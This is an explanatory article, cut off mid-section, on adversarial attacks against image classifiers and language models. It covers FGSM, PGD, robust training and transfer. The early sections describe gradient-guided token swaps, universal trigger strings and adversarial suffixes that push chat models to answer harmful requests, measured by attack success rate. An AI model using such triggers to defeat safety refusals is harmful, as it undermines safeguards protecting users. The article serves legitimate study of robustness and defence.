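# Adversarial attacks on language models: from image perturbations to trigger strings and internal representations

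## What an adversarial attack on a language model is

In an adversarial attack on a machine-learning model, an attacker deliberately alters the model's input to try to make it give a wrong or unwanted output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The attacker does not change the model itself, unlike in poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists a 1988 work by Kearns and Li and 2004 work on spam filters among the early known instances. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to generate adversarial examples for neural networks, and most of the early work that followed concerned images. Attacks on text use much of the same mathematics, but they have to work on a different kind of input.

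### From a sentence to next-token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for".

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or characters that the model processes as single units. Most common English words are one token each, while one 12-word German title comes to 27 tokens. Every token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), "Hello", "world" and "!" become 7592, 2088 and 999. These numbers are only labels, so tokens 7592 and 7593 may have nothing in common.

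The model then looks up each number in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. If each word of the example is one token, the example becomes five vectors.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two terms to the vector at each position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

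$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation, the vector that the model computes at layer $\ell$ and a given position. The attention term is a weighted sum of information from that position and the earlier ones, while the feed-forward term depends on that position alone. Through attention, the vector above "for" also depends on "thanks" and "long". An attacker who adds a few tokens anywhere before the end of a prompt can therefore change the activation at its last position, on which the prediction depends.

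At the top of the stack, the model rescales the last vector and multiplies it by a second table to get one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Raising the score of "the" by just 0.29 would make it as probable as "all". To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. Once "all" is appended, the probability of "the" is 0.77.

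Text classifiers work in much the same way, except that they output scores for a few labels, such as "Sports" and "Business". A chat model is a language model trained further to follow instructions and decline some requests. Its refusals are also sequences of tokens that were probable given the preceding text.

### Loss and gradient

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For next-token prediction, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the example continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53.

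The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each number in a set were increased slightly. During training, those numbers are the model's parameters, and the training program adjusts them slightly to lower the loss while keeping the text fixed. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. Suppose the input is three numbers and the gradient is (2, −0.5, 0). Raising the first number by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss, lowering the second by 0.01 adds about 0.005, and changing the third does nothing. The attacker can therefore tell which changes would raise the loss without trying any of them. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer computes the loss for that answer instead and changes the input to lower it.

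Small changes can have large effects because they add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed this for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.5 and a shift of 0.01, the sum rises by 5. Random shifts of the same size would largely cancel out. The same calculation underlies robust training, in which a model learns from inputs altered in this way.

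### Pixels can change slightly, tokens cannot

Images suit this method well. A digital image often stores each color value in 8 bits, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the full range, which is too small to notice. The attacker can change every pixel slightly at once without visibly changing the picture.

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can only replace one with another, not alter it slightly. Embeddings are continuous, so a gradient can be computed with respect to them, but a point close to the embedding of "mood" belongs to no token and nobody can type it. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, notes that methods taken straight from computer vision would produce meaningless text, and describes one attempt to avoid this by rounding the altered vectors to the nearest meaningful word vectors.

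Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, took a different way and used the gradient to score swaps. In terms of embeddings, the estimated change in loss from replacing a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$ is

$$(e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_{e} J$$

where $J$ is the loss. Take a current embedding of (1, 0) and a gradient of (2, −1). A candidate at (1.5, 0) scores 0.5 × 2, or +1. A candidate at (2, 3) scores 2 − 3, or −1, so the attacker would pass it over. The formula assumes that the loss changes along a straight line between the two embeddings. A swap is often a long jump, and the estimate can then be badly off.

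A text of 500 characters in an alphabet of 70 allows 34,500 single-character changes. Testing each one would require running the model 34,500 times, but an attacker can use the gradient to rank them all after one forward and one backward pass. In one *HotFlip* example, a news classifier labeled a sentence about Soweto "World" with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

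Readers can see changes to text, so attacks on text are usually required to preserve its meaning. Misspellings mostly do. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to label the altered news items, their median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. Replacing words without changing the meaning is harder. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review changes the classifier's output, but it also changes the correct answer, so the classifier has made no error. Once the researchers allowed only near-synonyms of the same part of speech, they could build just 41 adversarial examples against a sentiment classifier, from 2% of the test sentences it had classified correctly. These figures come from small 2017 models and are out of date, but in 2025 NIST still named discrete input and the need to preserve meaning as the main challenges for attacks on text.

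An attacker can avoid the problem by leaving the original text unchanged and adding something to it. In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, Millière (2023) describes an attack in general as an input designed to make a model behave in erroneous or unexpected ways, citing a paper on image classifiers by Madry and colleagues (2017, revised 2019). For attacks on text, he cites *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, in which Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) added short, seemingly meaningless token sequences to ordinary inputs.

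### Access, transfer and universal attacks

Only someone who can run the model's own calculations backwards can compute the gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients. NIST's definition also assumes that the attacker knows the training data, but computing the gradient does not require this. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access in the first sense.

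A black-box attacker has no access to the model's weights or gradients and can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Some services return confidence scores, which an attacker can use to estimate a gradient by trying different inputs. Others return only the final answer, so the attacker has to guess more. NIST uses the term "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

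A black-box attacker can also build the attack on a model they have full access to, called the source model, and then try it on the model they want to attack, called the target model. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model or an input it was not built for.

A universal attack is one fixed change that works on any input of a given kind. In text, it is usually a trigger, a short token string that pushes a model towards a chosen output when added to any such input. A trigger placed after a request to a chat model is called an adversarial suffix. To find a trigger, an attacker searches for a string that lowers the loss for the chosen output across many inputs at once.

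The word "universal" has caused some confusion. Wallace and colleagues use it to mean that a trigger works across inputs, while *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) disputes that triggers work reliably across models. Both can be right, since a string may succeed on nearly every prompt given to its source model and fail on every other model.

### Attack success rate

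The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which an attack has its intended effect. Studies define success differently. For question-answering models, Wallace and colleagues required the model's answer to match the target phrase exactly. Meade and colleagues counted the instructions to which a chat model responded harmfully, using Llama-Guard, a separate model, to label each response as harmful or harmless. Two rates are comparable only if they use the same inputs and the same test of success.

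A high ASR may also not be due mainly to the attack, because some models comply with harmful requests without any trigger. Meade and colleagues found that, on one set of malicious instructions, the chat model Vicuna-7B responded harmfully in 35% of cases without a trigger, while Llama2-7B-Chat never did. They therefore report ΔASR, the increase over the rate without the attack.

Suppose that 8 of 100 prompts succeed without the string and 35 succeed with it. The two rates are 8% and 35%, and

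$$\Delta\text{ASR} = 35 - 8 = 27 \text{ percentage points}$$

The figure of 27 is a net change. If the string also turned three of the original eight successes into refusals, it must have produced 30 new successes to give the same ΔASR. Meade and colleagues also set negative values to zero, so a string that lowered the rate from 8% to 5% would score 0 rather than −3. When many strings have no real effect, this rule slightly raises their average, because only chance increases count.

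### Surface cues and internal representations

An input can mislead a model through a surface cue, which is a word or pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the meaning of the task. It can also move the model's activations in a way that no reader would see in the text. Both routes work through the activations, but a person could find only the surface cue by studying the text and the training data.

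Wallace and colleagues' attack on models trained on SNLI is a clear case of the first route. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the researchers put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model labeled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with that label in the training data. The attack also worked with "tv", which has no negative meaning but was also strongly associated with contradiction. Adding it left the same model right on only 1.45% of entailment pairs. The researchers could pick "tv" from word counts, without computing a gradient.

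*HotFlip* illustrates the second route with a character-level classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the internal vector of a misspelled word with those of ordinary words. After "local" became "loral", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the top five. After "past" became "pas!t", the nearest words included "pasturing" and "pastor". Changes that a reader would recognize as typos had moved the vectors close to those of different words. The researchers thought this classifier was especially prone to such shifts because it built its word vectors from characters, so the size of the effect may differ in a transformer.

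Both attacks change the text, so they are data-space attacks. An attacker with white-box access can also alter the embeddings or activations directly, which is called a representation-space attack. The resulting vectors might not match those produced by any text.

One string may use both routes. Wallace and colleagues also built triggers for models that answer questions by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. Their trigger for "why" questions contained "because", the word most strongly associated with the text just before the answers to such questions. But their triggers for "who" questions contained "how", which never occurred within four tokens before an answer of that type. The best trigger they assembled purely from strongly associated words did only slightly better than adding the target answer alone. Simple word associations therefore explain part of the effect. The rest could still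 come from a learned pattern that word counts miss, such as token order. A researcher has to measure the activations to show that a string works by the second route.

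## Image classifiers, 2013 to 2019: small perturbations and robust training

Researchers worked out most of the mathematics of adversarial examples on image classifiers, often using two small datasets. MNIST contains grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and horses. Researchers still use the methods from this work, although the classifiers are out of date.

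### Imperceptible changes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a label of their choice. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a change $r$ and a target label $\ell$, they minimized

$$c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x + r, \ell) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

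The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the network becomes more confident in the label $\ell$, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. The condition on the right keeps every pixel within the valid range. They solved the problem with L-BFGS, an optimization method that follows the gradient over many steps and estimates how the gradient changes.

The researchers altered pictures of quite different things, too slightly for people to see, so that AlexNet, a photograph classifier from 2012, labeled all of them "ostrich". Much stronger random noise caused fewer errors. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" of the input space, close to ordinary images but so rare that random sampling almost never finds one. Others suspected that deep networks were so nonlinear that their output could jump unpredictably between neighboring points.

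### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly, and in a linear model many tiny changes to the input add up.

Consider a linear classifier that scores images of 784 pixels and answers "7" if the score is positive and "3" if it is negative. The average absolute weight is 0.1, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. By lowering the pixels with positive weights and raising those with negative weights, the attacker moves the score by

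$$784 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 3.92$$

An image's score falls from 3.5 (a 97% probability of being a 7) to −0.42 (40%), so the classifier now labels it a 3.

Random changes of the same size move the score far less. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.1 and a coin toss decides whether each pixel is raised or lowered, the standard deviation of the change in the score is √784 × 0.005, or 0.14, which is 28 times smaller than the deliberate change. This would explain why strong noise can leave a label intact when a much weaker attack changes it.

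Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on MNIST 3s and 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the images altered by 0.25 per pixel. A change of that size is visible, but the researchers accepted it because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from parts that are linear over wide ranges because this makes them easier to train. If the whole network is therefore nearly linear around an image, an attacker should be able to find an adversarial perturbation in one well-chosen step, without a long search such as L-BFGS.

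### The fast gradient sign method

The step follows from a first-order approximation of the loss. For a small change $\eta$,

$$J(x + \eta) \approx J(x) + \eta^{\top} \nabla_x J(x)$$

The attacker wants to make the last term as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. This term is a sum with one product per pixel, so the attacker can treat each pixel separately. If the gradient for a pixel is positive, the best change is $+\epsilon$, and if it is negative, the best change is $-\epsilon$. The result is

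$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With the gradient of (2, −0.5, 0) from the earlier example and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the change is (0.01, −0.01, 0) and the estimated rise in loss is 0.025. The size of each gradient value affects the rise but not the change, because each pixel has its own limit and the attacker gains nothing by using less than the full limit.

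The method takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, it caused an error rate of 89.4% in a small network on MNIST, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%. These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets, since a single crude step would be unlikely to land in one.

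FGSM takes little computation, which also made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the average of its losses on each original image and its FGSM version, recomputing the altered images as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they instead added random noise of the same size to the training images, the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%, as the coin-toss calculation would suggest. But they tested the network against the same one-step method they had used to train it.

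### Projected gradient descent

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image. In a network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss at first may later lower it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a paper they last revised in September 2019, took this method from earlier work and made it the center of both attack and defense. They write it as

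$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. The name refers to descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

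If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the projection moves any pixel that has risen more than $\epsilon$ above its original value back to $\epsilon$ above it, and any pixel that has fallen more than $\epsilon$ below back to $\epsilon$ below. In a two-pixel example, the original image is (0.50, 0.50), $\epsilon$ is 0.03 and the step size is 0.02. The attack starts at a random point in the allowed set, here (0.51, 0.49).

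| Step | Signs of the gradient | After the step | After the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, −) | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.53, 0.47) |
| 2 | (+, +) | (0.55, 0.49) | (0.53, 0.49) |
| 3 | (+, +) | (0.55, 0.51) | (0.53, 0.51) |

In the second step, the first pixel goes over its limit of 0.53, and the projection brings it back to 0.53. The gradient for the second pixel has changed sign, so the attack reverses that pixel's direction. If the signs at the original image were also (+, −), FGSM would move straight to (0.53, 0.47) and stop.

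For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let an attack change each color value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and trained the network against attacks of seven steps of size 2. The steps add up to 14, so an attack can reach the limit and still change direction.

### Attack and training as one problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the data. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed change could produce. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the problem becomes

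$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \, L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the most damaging change $\delta_i$ to each image while the parameters stay fixed. The outer minimization is the training, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low despite that change. Suppose an image has a loss of 0.1 under one set of parameters, but an attacker can raise it to 4.0. Under a second set, the loss is 0.3, and an attacker can raise it only to 0.9. On this image, ordinary training would favor the first set, and min-max training would favor the second.

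Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. They used this formulation to put earlier attacks and defenses into one framework. FGSM approximates a solution to the inner problem in one step, and PGD does so more thoroughly over several steps.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst allowed change lowers the score for the correct label by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example of the 7s and 3s, this is 0.05 × 78.4, or 3.92 again. A training program can subtract this amount from the score and minimize the resulting loss directly. A deep network has no such formula. Its loss has many local maxima within the allowed set, and PGD finds one that may not be the highest.

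If the true maximum loss for an image were low, no allowed change could fool the network on that image. But an attack only gives a lower bound on that maximum. The accuracy researchers measure under attack is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst allowed change, and a better attack can only lower the measured accuracy.

The outer problem is also difficult because the most damaging change depends on the parameters, which training keeps changing. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimization, shows that if a single change $\delta^*$ maximizes the loss for the current parameters, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters is the gradient of the ordinary loss at $x + \delta^*$. The training program can therefore run the attack, hold the altered image fixed, update the parameters as usual and repeat. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold,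 since the networks' loss is not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on the experimental result that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute per training step as ordinary training.

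### The evidence for PGD as the strongest first-order attack

Whether PGD training makes a network robust in general depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss. To investigate this, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points within the allowed set. For a given image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the set, so the runs had reached many different local maxima with similar losses.

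The researchers conjectured from this that no other first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on the gradient of the loss, would find much higher losses than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all first-order attacks. They added that most optimization in machine learning uses first-order methods, so this class covered the attacks that were practical at the time.

The experiments also show a limit of the linear explanation. Some successful changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. In a linear model, such changes would lower the loss.

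Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated peaks with much higher losses could still exist. If PGD reaches such a peak only from starting points that make up one millionth of the allowed set, the chance that all 100,000 runs miss it is about 90%. Such a region need not be very narrow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and a region that covers half the allowed range for 20 of them and the full range for the rest has about one millionth of the allowed set's volume. All the runs also used the same loss and the same kind of step, so they cannot show what an attack with a different loss, or one that does not use gradients, would find.

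The MNIST results also suggest caution about relying on a single attack run. The trained network's accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40 steps, 90.4% against 20 restarts of 40 steps, and 89.3% against 20 restarts of 100 steps. Even if the final losses are similar, a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the label of an image near the boundary between two classes.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

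On MNIST, with changes limited to 0.3 per pixel, the adversarially trained network classified at least 89.3% of images correctly under every white-box attack in the study. It classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly. The same type of network without adversarial training scored 99.2% on unaltered images and 6.4% under FGSM.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. The table gives the accuracy of the larger of two networks after three kinds of training.

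| Training images | Unaltered test images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight percentage points. FGSM training failed completely against PGD. The network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on them than on unaltered images, which suggests that it had learned to recognize traces of the one-step attack. These results show why testing only against the attack used in training is not enough.

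Newer experiments show the same failure. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained on FGSM examples with a limit of 8/255 had 0.00% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, while one trained with a limit of 4/255 had 61.58%. Mądry and colleagues had also found FGSM adequate for smaller changes, where the loss is close enough to linear that one step reaches nearly the same point as PGD.

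Mądry and colleagues built black-box attacks on separately trained source models, and these attacks were weaker. The strongest reduced accuracy to 95.4% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 attack used a copy with the same architecture and the same PGD training as the target, so the attacker would have to know a good deal about the target. Attacks built on an ordinarily trained copy reduced accuracy only to about 86%, so how well an attack transfers depends heavily on its source model.

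Robust training also required larger networks. A boundary that separates all the training images may still cut through the sets of allowed alterations around them, and a boundary that avoids those sets needs a more complicated shape. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks on PGD examples, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, widening the layers tenfold raised the accuracy of PGD-trained networks from 79.4% to 87.3% on unaltered images, but only from 43.7% to 45.8% under attack.

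The MNIST network's first layer helps explain why it did so much better than the CIFAR-10 network. The layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each set pixels below a certain brightness to zero, so a small change to a dark pixel had no effect. This works for digits in ink on blank paper, but photographs contain meaningful shades in between. The high MNIST score is therefore weak evidence that the method would do as well on harder images. The filters were also not enough by themselves. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

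### Later attacks and the state of CIFAR-10 in 2026

Many defenses that seemed robust when first published later failed under better attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore set up a common test. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of white-box and black-box attacks that had already reduced accuracy below the reported figure for almost every defense it was used to check.

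RobustBench's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model at 44.04% in late 2020, less than two points below the original 45.8%. An ordinary model scored 0.00%, and four later published defenses scored below 2%. The small drop supports the claim that PGD comes close to the worst case on networks trained against it, although AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robustness. RobustBench does not rank MNIST models, so there is no comparable figure for the 89.3%.

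Progress since then has been slow. The best model on the late-2020 leaderboard had an accuracy of 65.87% under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with the same limit of 8/255, and the best reached 75.28%. That model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Architecture accounts for part of the gap on unaltered images. The 98 models averaged 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier, but 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

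*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the record of 75.28% by adding a filter inside an adversarially trained model that had reached 73.71%, leaving its parameters unchanged. Wherever an internal value is close to its average over the training images, the filter replaces it with that average, which blocks both small changes in that range and the gradient. An attack that depends on gradients may therefore miss changes that would work, so some of the 1.6-point gain could reflect a harder search rather than a more robust model. The black-box part of AutoAttack reduces this concern but does not remove it.

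More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy under attack. They estimated from a series of smaller models that this accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

### What text lacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) depends on a continuous input. Apart from slight rounding, every point in the allowed set around an image is also an image, so the attack can take a small step in any direction and project the result back into the set to get a valid input. Tokens are discrete, so after a small step from a token's embedding, the nearest real token may still be the original one.

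The min-max problem can still be written for text if $\mathcal{S}$ is a finite list of substitutions, but the inner maximization is then a search through combinations. A sentence of ten words with five permitted synonyms for each has $6^{10}$ versions, or about 60 million, and a gradient is only a guide to which ones to try.

Deciding what $\mathcal{S}$ should contain is also much harder. The formulation assumes that no allowed change alters the correct label. For images, researchers settled on a limit per pixel, which a program can check by subtracting one image from the other. Even this limit doesn't always preserve the label. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model, and estimated from the answers that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. They attributed the predicted ceiling of 90% to such images and concluded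 that the attack rule needs to change.

Text has no limit comparable to the one on pixel changes in images. One new word can reverse the meaning of a review, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Each study of attacks on text therefore has to choose which changes to allow, such as misspellings, near-synonyms or added tokens, and check separately whether the correct answer has stayed the same. Some later work on adversarial training for language models avoided searching over discrete tokens by changing embeddings or activations, which can be adjusted in small steps.

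## Why attacks passed between image classifiers, 2014 to 2019

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed for one network could also fool networks with a different architecture, or ones trained on a separate sample of the data. The reason for this transfer is not obvious, because the attacker computes the example from the first network's gradient and the other networks have different weights. The classifiers in later experiments are long out of date, but the explanations for transfer also apply in principle to text.

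### Early transfer experiments

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, studied transfer as a black-box attack. The attacker sends inputs to the target model, records its answers and trains a substitute on them to use as the source model.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, transferred far less than untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. If the source model labels an altered photo of a dog "cat" and the target model labels it "horse", the untargeted attack has transferred but the targeted one has not. Examples built on several source models at once transferred better, probably because a change that fools all of them depends less on the peculiarities of any one.

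Targeted attacks can still transfer often between very similar networks. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) used PGD to attack a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. With each color value changed by at most 8/255, the attack produced the chosen label 99.6% of the time on the source network and 52.1% of the time on a second ResNet-18 trained from a different random starting point. With a looser limit on the total change, the rates were 99.9% and 82.5%.

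Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, related transfer to the complexity of the models and the alignment of their gradients. The role of alignment follows from the first-order approximation of the loss. If an attacker moves an input by a distance $\epsilon$ along the source model's gradient, the target model's loss rises by about

$$\epsilon \, \|\nabla L_{\text{target}}\| \cos\theta$$

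where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the source gradient is (3, 4) and the target gradient is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, and the attack is almost as effective as one built on the target itself. If the target gradient is (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the attack has no first-order effect.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues (2017) searched each model for a set of perpendicular directions that an attacker could combine freely and still fool it. These sets overlapped considerably between models, and the researchers identified this overlap as a source of transfer. The overlap does not explain why separately trained models share such directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the directions correspond to real patterns in the data.

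### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each input:

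$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition even for $\gamma = 0$. It helps classify ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose that each image consists of just two numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with noise of 0.1. Once scaled, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the label, so they are equally useful. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula for what remains of a linear feature's usefulness under attack. For a single input number with an overall standard deviation of $s$, it reduces to

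$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] - \frac{\epsilon}{s}$$

If the attacker can move an image by 0.2, the first number's correlation falls to 0.71 − 0.2/1.41, or 0.57. The second number's correlation falls to 0.71 − 0.2/0.141, or −0.71, so it now indicates the wrong class.

Nothing in ordinary training favors the first number. If the noise is Gaussian, the most accurate classifier weights each number by its average divided by its noise variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. This classifier gets 92% of ordinary images right, but only about 50% after the attacker moves each one by 0.2 in the worst direction.

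Ilyas and colleagues worked out what robust training learns in a slightly simplified version of this Gaussian problem. It behaves as if each noise variance $\sigma^2$ were larger than it is:

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

Here $\lambda$ falls as the attacker's limit rises. With a $\lambda$ of 10, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The classifier is now right on 86% of ordinary images and 79% of attacked ones. It has lost accuracy on ordinary images because it relies less on a number that predicts the label. This could explain the similar loss that Mądry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10.

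### A training set without non-robust features

If non-robust features in the data cause the problem, ordinary training on data without them should produce a fairly robust network. Nobody can list such features in photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They took the activations in its second-to-last layer, written $g(x)$, as the features that it uses. For each training image $x$, they started from another training image chosen at random and altered it by gradient descent to solve

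$$\min_{x_r} \; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The new image $x_r$ produces nearly the same activations as $x$ and receives the same label. Any other features should come from the random starting image, which is unrelated to that label.

The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. They limited the square root of the sum of the squared changes an attack made to an image's color values. A limit of 0.5, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, allows a change of about 2/255 to each, so the results are not comparable with those for attacks limited to 8/255 per value.

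| Training method and data | Unaltered test images | Attack limit 0.25 | Attack limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

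The third network was trained without adversarial examples, yet it resisted the weaker attack about half the time. The control in the last row rules out the filtering procedure as the cause. A weak test is also an unlikely explanation, because attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the third network's accuracy by no more than two points.

The new network, trained on the filtered images, gained only part of the robust network's resistance. Under the weaker attack, it scored 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on filtered test images and about 48% on ordinary test images. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the difference between filtered and ordinary images.

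### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment tested whether a network could learn from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to the next class in a fixed order, then labeled it as that class. For example, an altered image of a bird still looked like a bird to a person, but the network classified it as a cat, and its new label was "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

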